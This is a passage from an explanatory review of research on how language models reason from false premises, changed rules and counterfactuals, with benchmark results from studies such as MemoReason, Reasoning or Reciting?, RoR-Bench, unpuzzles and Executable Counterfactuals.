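It is also unclear how many of the errors came from memory. Wang and Liu read some of the explanations and found many that appealed to real-world facts, but they have not yet counted how often a wrong answer matches the real database or tested what the models know about football without the tables.

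### What the wrong answers contain

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then replaced the names, numbers and dates in each document with invented values to produce ten fictitious versions. Rules keep each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still add up to the total and events stay in order. One fictitious question asks how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The answer is 11, but Olmo 3 7B Instruct answered 9.

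The real and fictitious versions share the same sentence structure and require the same steps, so harder questions can't explain a difference in accuracy, as they could in CofCA. The remaining gap was modest. The nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points overall, though on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, every model lost a statistically significant 6.5 to 8.1 points. CofCA tested older models, so the better control may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. Even a small gap matters when accuracy is high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, which means its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

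Tighidet and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers were rarely the answers for the original document. If the models were reverting to the real facts, such answers should have been common. On reasoning questions, the paper's measure of them ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models.

One reason not to read too much into this is that the fictitious documents mostly test content that is unfamiliar to the model, rather than content that contradicts what it has learned. No model has learned anything about Velanthor, so there is no stored fact to override. The annotators also toned down descriptions that would have given away the original subject, because they wanted to test reasoning from the document and not the handling of contradictions.

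To address this, Tighidet and colleagues ran a follow-up on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The text might, for example, give the wrong year for a famous event. The measure stayed between 1.95% and 3.22%.

The other problem is that the follow-up averaged over all questions and counted a question as zero if the model never got it wrong, which lowers the figure for accurate models. The main results seem to use the same method, since 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 41 wrong answers to simple reading questions would be less than half an answer. An upper limit can be calculated from the published figures. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.84% over 300 reasoning questions with ten versions each, which can represent at most 85 of its 307 wrong answers. So up to 28% of its errors could have been the real-world answer, far more than 2.84%, but most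 were still something else.

Another experiment mixed real and invented details in the same document. Most models were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the details were invented, and their accuracy recovered by less than a point when all of them were. Memory and text conflict most in mixed documents, so the conflict may have lowered accuracy slightly more than unfamiliarity alone, but the recovery is too small to be sure.

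Training a model to reason at length did not close the gap either, although it had removed most of the belief bias in syllogisms. Olmo 3 7B Think, which writes a chain of thought, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the real documents and 12.6 on the fictitious ones, so its gap between the two was slightly larger. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high did not reduce its gap.

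Tighidet and colleagues leave the cause open. Familiar names might make it easier to keep track of who did what, but the evidence for this is mixed. On questions whose answers stayed the same, inventing only the names lowered Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while inventing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B's by 4.5. In the one model for which they checked this, losses were not larger on documents with more common names. Their results show that a model can do worse on altered documents without reverting to the real facts, so the gaps in CofCA and ContraTable can't establish on their own that models fell back on the real facts.

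### Reading a false fact and reasoning from it

Models can mishandle even a single false statement if the prompt doesn't make clear that they should treat it as true. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 small open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The prompts included no instruction on whether to believe the statement, and the models were erratic. Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory differed by 95 percentage points between this question format and a sentence-completion format beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells before the question raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B, an older model, followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of passage often had the opposite effect.

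Larger models answered from memory more often than smaller ones, partly because the smaller ones had memorized less. The Pythia models up to 2.8B could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, so when they repeated an author from the prompt, they had no remembered answer to override.

Clear instructions seem to make models much more reliable at simple lookups. ContraTable instructed models to use only the tables, and false values lowered the scores of the first four models listed in the table by at most 1.6 points on lookups, but by between 6 and 20 points on joins. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2024, was the exception on lookups, where it lost nearly 20 points.

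MemoReason gives weaker support for the same pattern. The models lost between 7.4 and 15.7 points on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates, and between 1.9 and 9.3 on questions whose answers the document stated. Eight of the nine models lost more on the inference questions. If arithmetic and date questions are included, though, the difference nearly disappears for some models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost 8.0 points on all the reasoning questions together and 7.8 on the questions with stated answers.

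The number of steps may not matter most. In CRiT-QA's full test, which adds misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9% on two-hop questions, 45.1% on three-hop questions and 40.7% on four-hop questions. Yun and colleagues added another misleading chain of facts for every extra hop, so even the drop at four hops may have come from the extra misleading facts.

Still, remembered facts interfere more often when a model has to derive something from a false fact than when it only has to read it. Wang and Liu attribute this to the model having to carry the false value through later steps. In a lookup, the model can copy a player's false citizenship from the table. To find the capital of that player's country, it has to use the false citizenship to find the right row in another table, while it still associates the player with the real country.

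## Doing a familiar task under changed rules

The false premises so far changed facts, such as which country Paris is in, but a premise can also change the rules of a task. Someone who adds numbers in base 9 has to follow a familiar procedure with one setting changed, without having to suppose anything false about the world. Base 10 is the default condition of the task, meaning the rules under which it normally appears in training text.

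In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89, because 7 + 2 = 9 and 2 + 6 = 8. In base 9, the answer is 100. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so any column that reaches nine carries. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so we again write 0 and carry 1. (Converted to base 10, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) In both bases, we add each column from the right and carry whenever the total reaches the base. A model that has learned this procedure can do both sums, but one that has only memorised "27 + 62 = 89" can do only the first.

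*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that changing the base is an intervention in Pearl's terms. The model has no hidden circumstances to infer, so its mistakes in base 9 are not evidence about its ability to do abduction.

### Understanding a rule and applying it

The best-known study of changed rules is *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), a different team from CofCA's. It describes a task as a function that turns an input into an output under a stated set of conditions, called a world. In its example, the function is addition, the input is "27 + 62" and the world is base 10 or base 9. Most tests give a model new inputs in the default world, but this study changed the world instead. If the problems are equally hard in both worlds, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well in each, and a drop in the changed world suggests that part of its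 skill is specific to the default.

They did this for 11 tasks, which also included writing code to draw objects upside down, finding chords on a retuned guitar, and naming notes of well-known melodies in unusual keys. They tested GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM 2. All four are now obsolete, and none was a reasoning model.

A wrong answer in base 9 might only mean that the model hasn't learned what base 9 is. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question under the same changed rule. For addition, they gave the model a number and asked for the next one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, and a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. If a model passes the check and still gets the sums wrong, it has learned the rule but fails to apply it to addition.

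The table shows some of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual (%) | Accuracy, changed (%) | Comprehension check, changed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 0 | List positions start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
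| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects in a room | Usual compass directions | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Numbers all the same or all different | Exactly two cards share a number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Subject, verb, object | Verb, object, subject | 76.0 | 70.0 | 99.0 |

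The chess result shows why the check is useful. GPT-4 always located the knights and bishops correctly in the changed position, but its judgments of the openings were barely more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. In the room task, the check was part of the answer. GPT-4 stated the swapped directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 23 of 100 rooms, compared with about 17 expected from guessing.

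We often can't draw a conclusion from the weaker models' scores because they fail the check. Claude 1.3 got 0.9% of the base 9 sums right with a chain of thought, but it had failed more than half of the base 9 checks, so it may not have understood the rule.

The gap varied widely. GPT-4 scored only 6 points lower when the word order changed. PaLM 2 did slightly better with the compass rotated 180 degrees (91%) than with the usual directions (84%).

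Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 with some changed rules. In SET, it scored 100% under the usual rule with or without a chain of thought. Under the changed rule, a chain of thought raised its score from 21% to 61%. This fits the idea that GPT-4 had a ready-made method for the usual game but had to work out the changed one. In base 8, however, asking for a chain of thought lowered its score from 82.3% to 60.2%.

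### Common variants and believable premises

When answering directly, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, so closeness to base 10 can't explain this. Wu and colleagues see this as an effect like memorisation, in which models do better under more common conditions.

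They found a similar pattern for guitar tunings, but the evidence is much thinner. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop D", a popular one that lowers the bottom string. With a chain of thought, it got 25.8% of the chords right, against 24.2% for an uncommon tuning that also changes one string, a difference of two chords out of 120.

One of the 11 tasks changes the facts but not the rules. Wu and colleagues took 81 problems from FOLIO, the set of logic problems mentioned earlier, and rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. Part of that gap comes from selecting problems where GPT-4 already judged every premise true and its judgment of the conclusion matched the correct answer, so it could have answered the original versions without using the premises.

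They also analysed all 1,204 FOLIO problems unaltered. They asked each model to label each premise and conclusion as true, false or uncertain, then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an answer would be correct. Its inputs were the number of premises, the proportions of premises the model considered true, false and uncertain, and whether the model's opinion of the conclusion matched the correct verdict. If a model reasons only from the premises, its beliefs should not help predict its accuracy.

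All four models did better when they judged more of the premises to be true, and worse when they judged more to be false or uncertain. They also did better when their judgment of the conclusion matched the verdict. Most of these effects were statistically significant. This is consistent with the belief bias other researchers found in syllogisms, but a regression on existing problems can't rule out that those with less believable premises were also harder in other ways.

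### Are the changed tasks harder?

The comparison depends on the two versions being equally difficult, and Wu and colleagues admit that they could not always ensure this. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 tend to have longer answers. A musician naming a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

The sums in bases 8 and 9 also required carrying more often. The researchers used only sums whose written answer differs from the base 10 answer, so all of them involve carrying, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. But GPT-4 got almost all of its base 10 sums right, including those with a carry, so carrying itself was not the obstacle.

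Their gaps could also be too small. The models had surely seen some base 9 arithmetic in training, and a truly new rule might have been harder for them. A model could also solve some of the rewritten logic problems by translating them back. If the new premises have "headphones" where the old ones had "dogs", the model can swap "dogs" back in and reason about the familiar version.

Wu and colleagues put up to 16 solved sums in the prompt, with the steps written out, and found that this reduced the gap in GPT-4's accuracy on addition problems.

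| Solved examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example brought GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 close to its accuracy in base 10. In bases 11 and 16, which use letters as extra digits, one example lowered its accuracy. With 16 examples, it was still 11 to 13 points less accurate in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples were unlikely to close the gap because the improvement was levelling off. The levelling off is less clear in base 11, where accuracy rose by 7 points between 8 and 16 examples.

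Accuracy fell more with longer sums in the unfamiliar bases than in base 10. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's score from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11. If each step carries some risk of error, a less reliable procedure will fail more often as the steps add up. Wu and colleagues suggest that memorised results limited the drop in base 10.

GPT-4 beat chance on most of the changed tasks, and models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of some transferable skill, and say that one model can both reason and recite.

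The authors hypothesize that people can adapt to changed rules if they have enough time. They did not test this, so the study does not show how large a gap people would have.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have made that comparison for letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the one after it. In 2023, psychologists reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that the model could reason by analogy.

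Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the problems might resemble GPT-3's training data. They reordered the alphabet so that it began "x y l k w b f z t n" and ended "p d i c s e". In this alphabet, if "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" should become "p d i s". Some problems also used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all the problem types.

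Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, especially with symbols.

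The contrast was weaker on harder problems. When the second string also differed in some way, for example by running backwards, people scored only 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the psychologists who made the original claim, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting, so a model could understand the analogy and still get the answer wrong. They let a January 2024 version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the letters' positions. Its accuracy then did not differ significantly from that of the people they tested.

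By the paper's count, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems. It failed all 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter and 14 of the 20 that required sorting a sequence, but solved 64 of the 80 problems of the other four types. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed an alternative rule that was also a valid reading of the problem. For instance, swapping the second and fourth letters can give the same result as sorting on one string but a different result on the next.

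Lewis and Mitchell answer that the problems don't require counting. To find the letter after "c", a solver only has to see which letter follows it in the list, without knowing its position. Their comprehension checks support this. GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter in an altered alphabet, and it gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time.

Webb and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. They told the version without code to give only its answer. The version with code could write at any length, and it typically reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may have come from the chain of thought. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

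One group of problems, which asked GPT-4 to extend a sequence by a step of two letters, gives some support to their view. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten, and the one it solved was the only one where it had used code to measure the step.

Lewis and Mitchell found another performance gap that counting is less likely to explain. They tested people and models on 3 × 3 grids of digits with one entry left blank. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. When the blank was in a random place, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed its score, so the position of the blank affected its accuracy more than the familiarity of the contents did.

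### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

In the tests above, the prompt states the new rule. A test can also alter a well-known puzzle without pointing out the change, so that the puzzle still looks familiar but the remembered solution is wrong. The model then has to notice the change as well as apply it.

For *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and made a small change to each. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. On this benchmark, RoR-Bench, OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original problems and 29.9% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and GPT-4o from 72.9% to 21.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on the altered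 problems with extended thinking (25.1%) as without it (26.8%).

Someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably thinks they will, so a model might reasonably treat "opposite directions" as a mistake. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problems contained no mistakes and to follow the literal wording. The instruction raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0% but DeepSeek-R1's only to 26.3%. It also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems dropped from 81.9% to 44.4%, and models refused to say whether a game was fair because the problem didn't define fairness.

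Models were especially poor at recognising that a problem had no solution. o1 got 13.8% of the 32 unsolvable problems in the altered set right. But these problems don't account for the overall gap, since o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the altered set without them.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed hard puzzles to make them trivial and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two colours must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences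 are 2, 2 and 4, so it is impossible. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

o1 correctly answered "yes" to this unpuzzle, but it did so by repeating the original puzzle's argument about remainders and finding no contradiction. It never mentioned the simple pairing. Malek and colleagues found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 gave nearly the whole original solution and a wrong answer.

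They also added a comparison that RoR-Bench lacks, rewriting 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model scored higher on the reworded versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The models could therefore solve some easy problems that they failed when the wording resembled a famous puzzle. But GPT-4o still missed nearly half of the reworded versions, so recitation doesn't account for all of its errors.

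In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a model drops the changed condition. One of their puzzles alters the rabbit problem that produces the Fibonacci sequence by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual sequence.

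The researchers use the model's own reasoning to check comprehension. Another language model reads the first 15 paragraphs and judges whether they take the changed condition into account, and the researchers calculate accuracy only over the answers that pass. On 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.1% by this measure and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, scored 49.2%. QwQ took the condition into account slightly more often but was less accurate when it did. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't firm evidence that reasoning training reduced accuracy. But reasoning models are usually much better at competition mathematics, and QwQ showed no advantage here.

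Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy fell little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped steeply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of such paragraphs tended to grow as the reasoning went on, as the models drifted from the altered problem back to the original.

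### Newer models and the remembered solution

The unpuzzles give the clearest comparison between generations, because Malek and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 97 pairs.

| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
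| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

For o3, the gap had closed on the 64 unpuzzles that had a reworded version. It scored 73% on the original puzzles, 75% on the unpuzzles and 80% on the reworded versions. The difference between the last two scores is only about three problems.

RoR-Bench shows no such progress between GPT-4o and o1, whose gaps were 52 and 56 points. Yan and colleagues did not test o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out later. The kind of change may also matter, since an unpuzzle is still a sensible question with an obvious answer, while many altered RoR-Bench problems require something that can't happen.

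None of these studies tested a model from 2026 under changed rules. The gaps for base 9 sums and shuffled alphabets come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and the large gaps on RoR-Bench come from models available by April 2025. These results can't show whether current models still have the same gaps. Scores on difficult puzzles can change within months. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of the 50 it tried. Those puzzles followed the ordinary rules of Sudoku, so the improvement doesn't measure how well the newer model would handle changed rules.

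## Working out what would have happened

Someone adding in base 9 needs to be told only the base, but other "what if" questions leave out a fact that the reasoner has to infer from what happened. Suppose a caterer charges $68 a tray, takes 14% off that price, and adds an unstated service fee for each tray. Six trays came to $353.88. What would eleven have cost? Changing the order from six to eleven is an intervention, but the answer also depends on the fee, which can only be worked out from the bill for six. Inferring the fee from the bill is abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps.

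Six trays cost 6 × $68 = $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 of the bill is fees, or $0.50 a tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. If the question had stated the fee, an intervention would have been enough to answer it, without the bill for six trays.

The caterer example comes from *Executable Counterfactuals*, which pairs questions of this kind with versions that reveal the hidden value. The paper argues that many tests of counterfactual reasoning have no hidden value, so they measure only reasoning about interventions and overstate how well models reason about counterfactuals.

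### Formal tests before 2026

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, has about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels, with correct answers derived from structural models. Wrong answers are hard to interpret. As *Executable Counterfactuals* points out, some CLadder questions require advanced methods from causal statistics, so a language model could fail by misreading the causal structure, choosing the wrong method or making an arithmetic mistake.

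CounterBench (2025) gives the model a complete causal structure and asks, for example, whether Y would still have occurred if X had not. The model therefore has the information it needs to change X and work out the consequences.

Current models do fairly well on tests with definite answers. *The Illusion of What If* includes results for six models from late 2025 and 2026, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They scored 76.7% to 85.7% on CounterBench and 89.7% to 93.0% on IfQA, the set of "if" questions on which GPT-3 scored 27.4% in 2023.

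### Working backwards through a program

Most of the problems in *Executable Counterfactuals* are about short computer programs. One program takes two inputs, x and r. It keeps two totals, A and B, both starting at 0, and runs for x rounds, numbered from 0. In round n it adds r + n to A and 2n to B, then subtracts 5 from A if A is larger than B. After the last round it adds the two totals, divides the sum by 5 and drops any remainder.

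The prompt states that the program returned 36 when x was 10, but doesn't give the value of r. Without running the code, the model has to work out what the program could have returned if x had been 8 and everything else had stayed the same.

1. Abduction finds r. B doesn't depend on r, and after ten rounds it is 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. For the program to return 36, A and B must add up to between 180 and 184, so A must be between 90 and 94. If r is 8, A ends at 85. If r is 9, it ends at 90, and if r is 10, it ends at 95. So r was 9, assuming it was a whole number.
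2. Intervention sets x to 8 and keeps r at 9.
3. Prediction runs the program again. After eight rounds A is 60 and B is 56, which add up to 116, so the program would have returned 23.

A model that assumed r was 3 would answer 19. Some models made this kind of mistake, including one that assumed r was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex.

The evidence does not always determine the hidden value. If the program had returned 35, r could have been 7 or 8, and the answer for x = 8 would be 22 in one case and 21 in the other. On such problems the model has to list every possible answer. The table shows how often models from 2024 and 2025 gave exactly the right list when the value was hidden.

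| Exactly right (%) | Simple conditions | Nested conditions | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 9.0 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 47.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

When the prompt revealed the hidden numbers, reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect. Without them, o4-mini scored about 10 points below a perfect score on nested conditions, about 25 below on simple conditions and on loops, and nearly 60 below on programs with three hidden numbers. The researchers report an overall drop of 25 to 40% for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. By their scores, the reasoning models got less than half of the counterfactual questions right only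 on programs with three hidden numbers, although the researchers write that this was true of counterfactual questions in general.

Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10% on loops, although they could score over 70% on the same programs when they knew r.

The researchers also wrote everyday arithmetic problems like the one about the caterer. Here they give scores for both versions, model by model.

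| Accuracy (%) | Hidden value revealed | Hidden value to be inferred | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 39.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1 | 82.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3 | 60.7 | 14.6 |

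All eight models did worse when they had to infer the hidden value. But a correct answer doesn't prove that a model inferred it. Everything on the caterer's bill is charged by the tray, so a model can multiply $353.88 by 11/6 and get $648.78 without working out the fee. If the caterer had charged one flat fee for the whole order, the model could instead add the discounted price of five more trays to the old bill. These are versions of Pearl's shortcut for linear models. Conditions and loops make such shortcuts much harder to find, which may be one reason GPT-4o lost far more on the loops than on the arithmetic.

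### How much of the drop comes from abduction?

In each pair, the question that hides the number requires abduction, but it can also have several correct answers, while the question that reveals the number has only one. An incomplete list gets no credit in the scores above. With partial credit, o4-mini's score on simple conditions rises from 76.2% to 91.1%, and GPT-4o's from 25.6% to 50.6%. So in some of the apparent failures, the model found one possible history but missed another.

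The programs with three hidden numbers have a further problem. In one published prompt, a program returned 3,640 when x was 16, and the model has to work out what it could have returned when x was 18. If the hidden numbers are a, b and c, the program returns (x + a) × (a + b × c) unless a equals x. Hidden numbers of 10, 10 and 13 fit the observation, since 26 × 140 = 3,640, and give 3,920 when x is 18. But 19, 5 and 17 also fit, and they give 3,848. Larger numbers give more answers, and the prompt doesn't limit their size. The official list presumably depends on limits that the model was never told, which might explain why o4-mini did so much worse on this set than on the others.

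Hidden numbers also mean more arithmetic. A model that is given r in the loop problem has to compute eight rounds once. If r is hidden, the model may first have to compute ten rounds for each of several candidate values, and it could make an error in any of them.

The researchers had o4-mini rate the strategy and arithmetic of each written solution separately, from 1 to 5. Larger Qwen2.5 models got better ratings for arithmetic but not for strategy. The 7B model beat the 32B model on strategy in three of the four sets of programs, though the 32B model got more answers right in all four. The researchers conclude that making models larger does not teach them abduction.

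However, the researchers told o4-mini to give the top rating only to solutions that set up an equation for the hidden number. Solutions that began by trying values of r got the lowest rating. Trying values is slow, but it is a legitimate way to infer r, and the worked example above uses it to get from A's range to r = 9. The strategy ratings therefore partly measure whether a model used the researchers' preferred method.

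Finding r means working out which value made the program return 36, which is a question about what actually happened rather than a counterfactual one. A model that can't find r will get the counterfactual question wrong, however good it is at supposing that x was 8. A third version of each problem, asking only for r, would have shown how many of the errors arose at that step.

Abduction is harder still when several hidden circumstances fit the evidence and some are more probable than others. The reasoner then has to work out the result for each and average the results, weighted by probability, which statisticians call marginalisation. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) examined models with extra training on causal problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check scores the answers.) The models did much better on small problems with no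 randomness to average over than on questions that required both abduction and marginalisation. They had difficulty with the harder questions even when there were few variables, so problem size probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Which stage goes wrong

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the task into four stages and tested each one separately to find where models fail. They used 11 existing datasets of text, images, code and arithmetic. At each stage they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier ones, so that an early mistake could not affect a later result.

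In one example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. The model is asked what the student would have scored with tutoring. It first has to identify the variables, which are the thing that changes (tutoring), the background (family income), the outcome (exam score) and the mediator (hours of study), through which tutoring has some of its effect. Next it draws arrows to show which variables affect which. It then identifies the change that the question supposes, and finally works out the new mediator and outcome.

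The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, did well at the two middle stages. They mostly scored above 90 out of 100 for drawing the arrows and usually recognised the hypothetical change. But the arrows were easy to draw because, as the researchers note, they follow fixed rules once the model knows which variable plays which role.

The first and last stages were harder. Models often failed to identify the mediator, which the text usually leaves unstated. They also struggled to work out the final outcome, even when given the correct variables, arrows and change. GPT-5's outcome scores ranged from 88.0 on short text questions to 69.4 on a code-writing task, and Llama 4 Scout's ranged from 63.5 to 39.2 on the same two datasets. Yang and colleagues tried asking four models for a chain of thought, which raised their outcome scores by only 2 to 5 points.

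Some of the models' apparent errors in identifying mediators may come from flaws in the answer key. One item describes a person who collapses while running a marathon, and the expected mediator is dehydration. When a model suggested overexertion, the researchers treated this as overthinking. But nothing in the sentence favours dehydration, and many readers would have said overexertion.

The study also leaves out abduction. In the tutoring example, the researchers' formula calculates the new hours of study (nine) from tutoring and family income, then the new exam score (85) from tutoring, income and hours. It doesn't use the student's actual score of 78. A student from a similar family who had scored 60 would also get 85, although the low score is evidence of some other difficulty that tutoring might not remove. This is the same mistake as leaving out Joe's U in the homework example from *Causal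 Inference in Statistics*. The four stages therefore test how well a model predicts the effects of an intervention rather than how well it performs abduction, so their results are compatible with the finding in *Executable Counterfactuals* that models consistently fail at abduction.

### Hedging and inventing

In the program problems, a model can check every candidate for r. A story rarely lists the hidden circumstances, so the reasoner has to decide which ones are plausible enough to consider. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases about cause and effect, 1,241 of them counterfactual. The model must label each counterfactual claim "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", where "conditional" means that the story doesn't give enough information to decide.

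In one case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The claim is that the machine would not have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button, and the correct answer is "valid". In another, the question is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The correct answer is "conditional", because Portland had different players, coaches and injuries.

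The researchers report the following results for 200 of the counterfactual cases. The rows don't add up to 100% because the table includes only the main kinds of error.

| Share of cases (%) | Correct | Invented a mechanism | Hedged | "Fatalism" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 27.5 | 3 | 10 |
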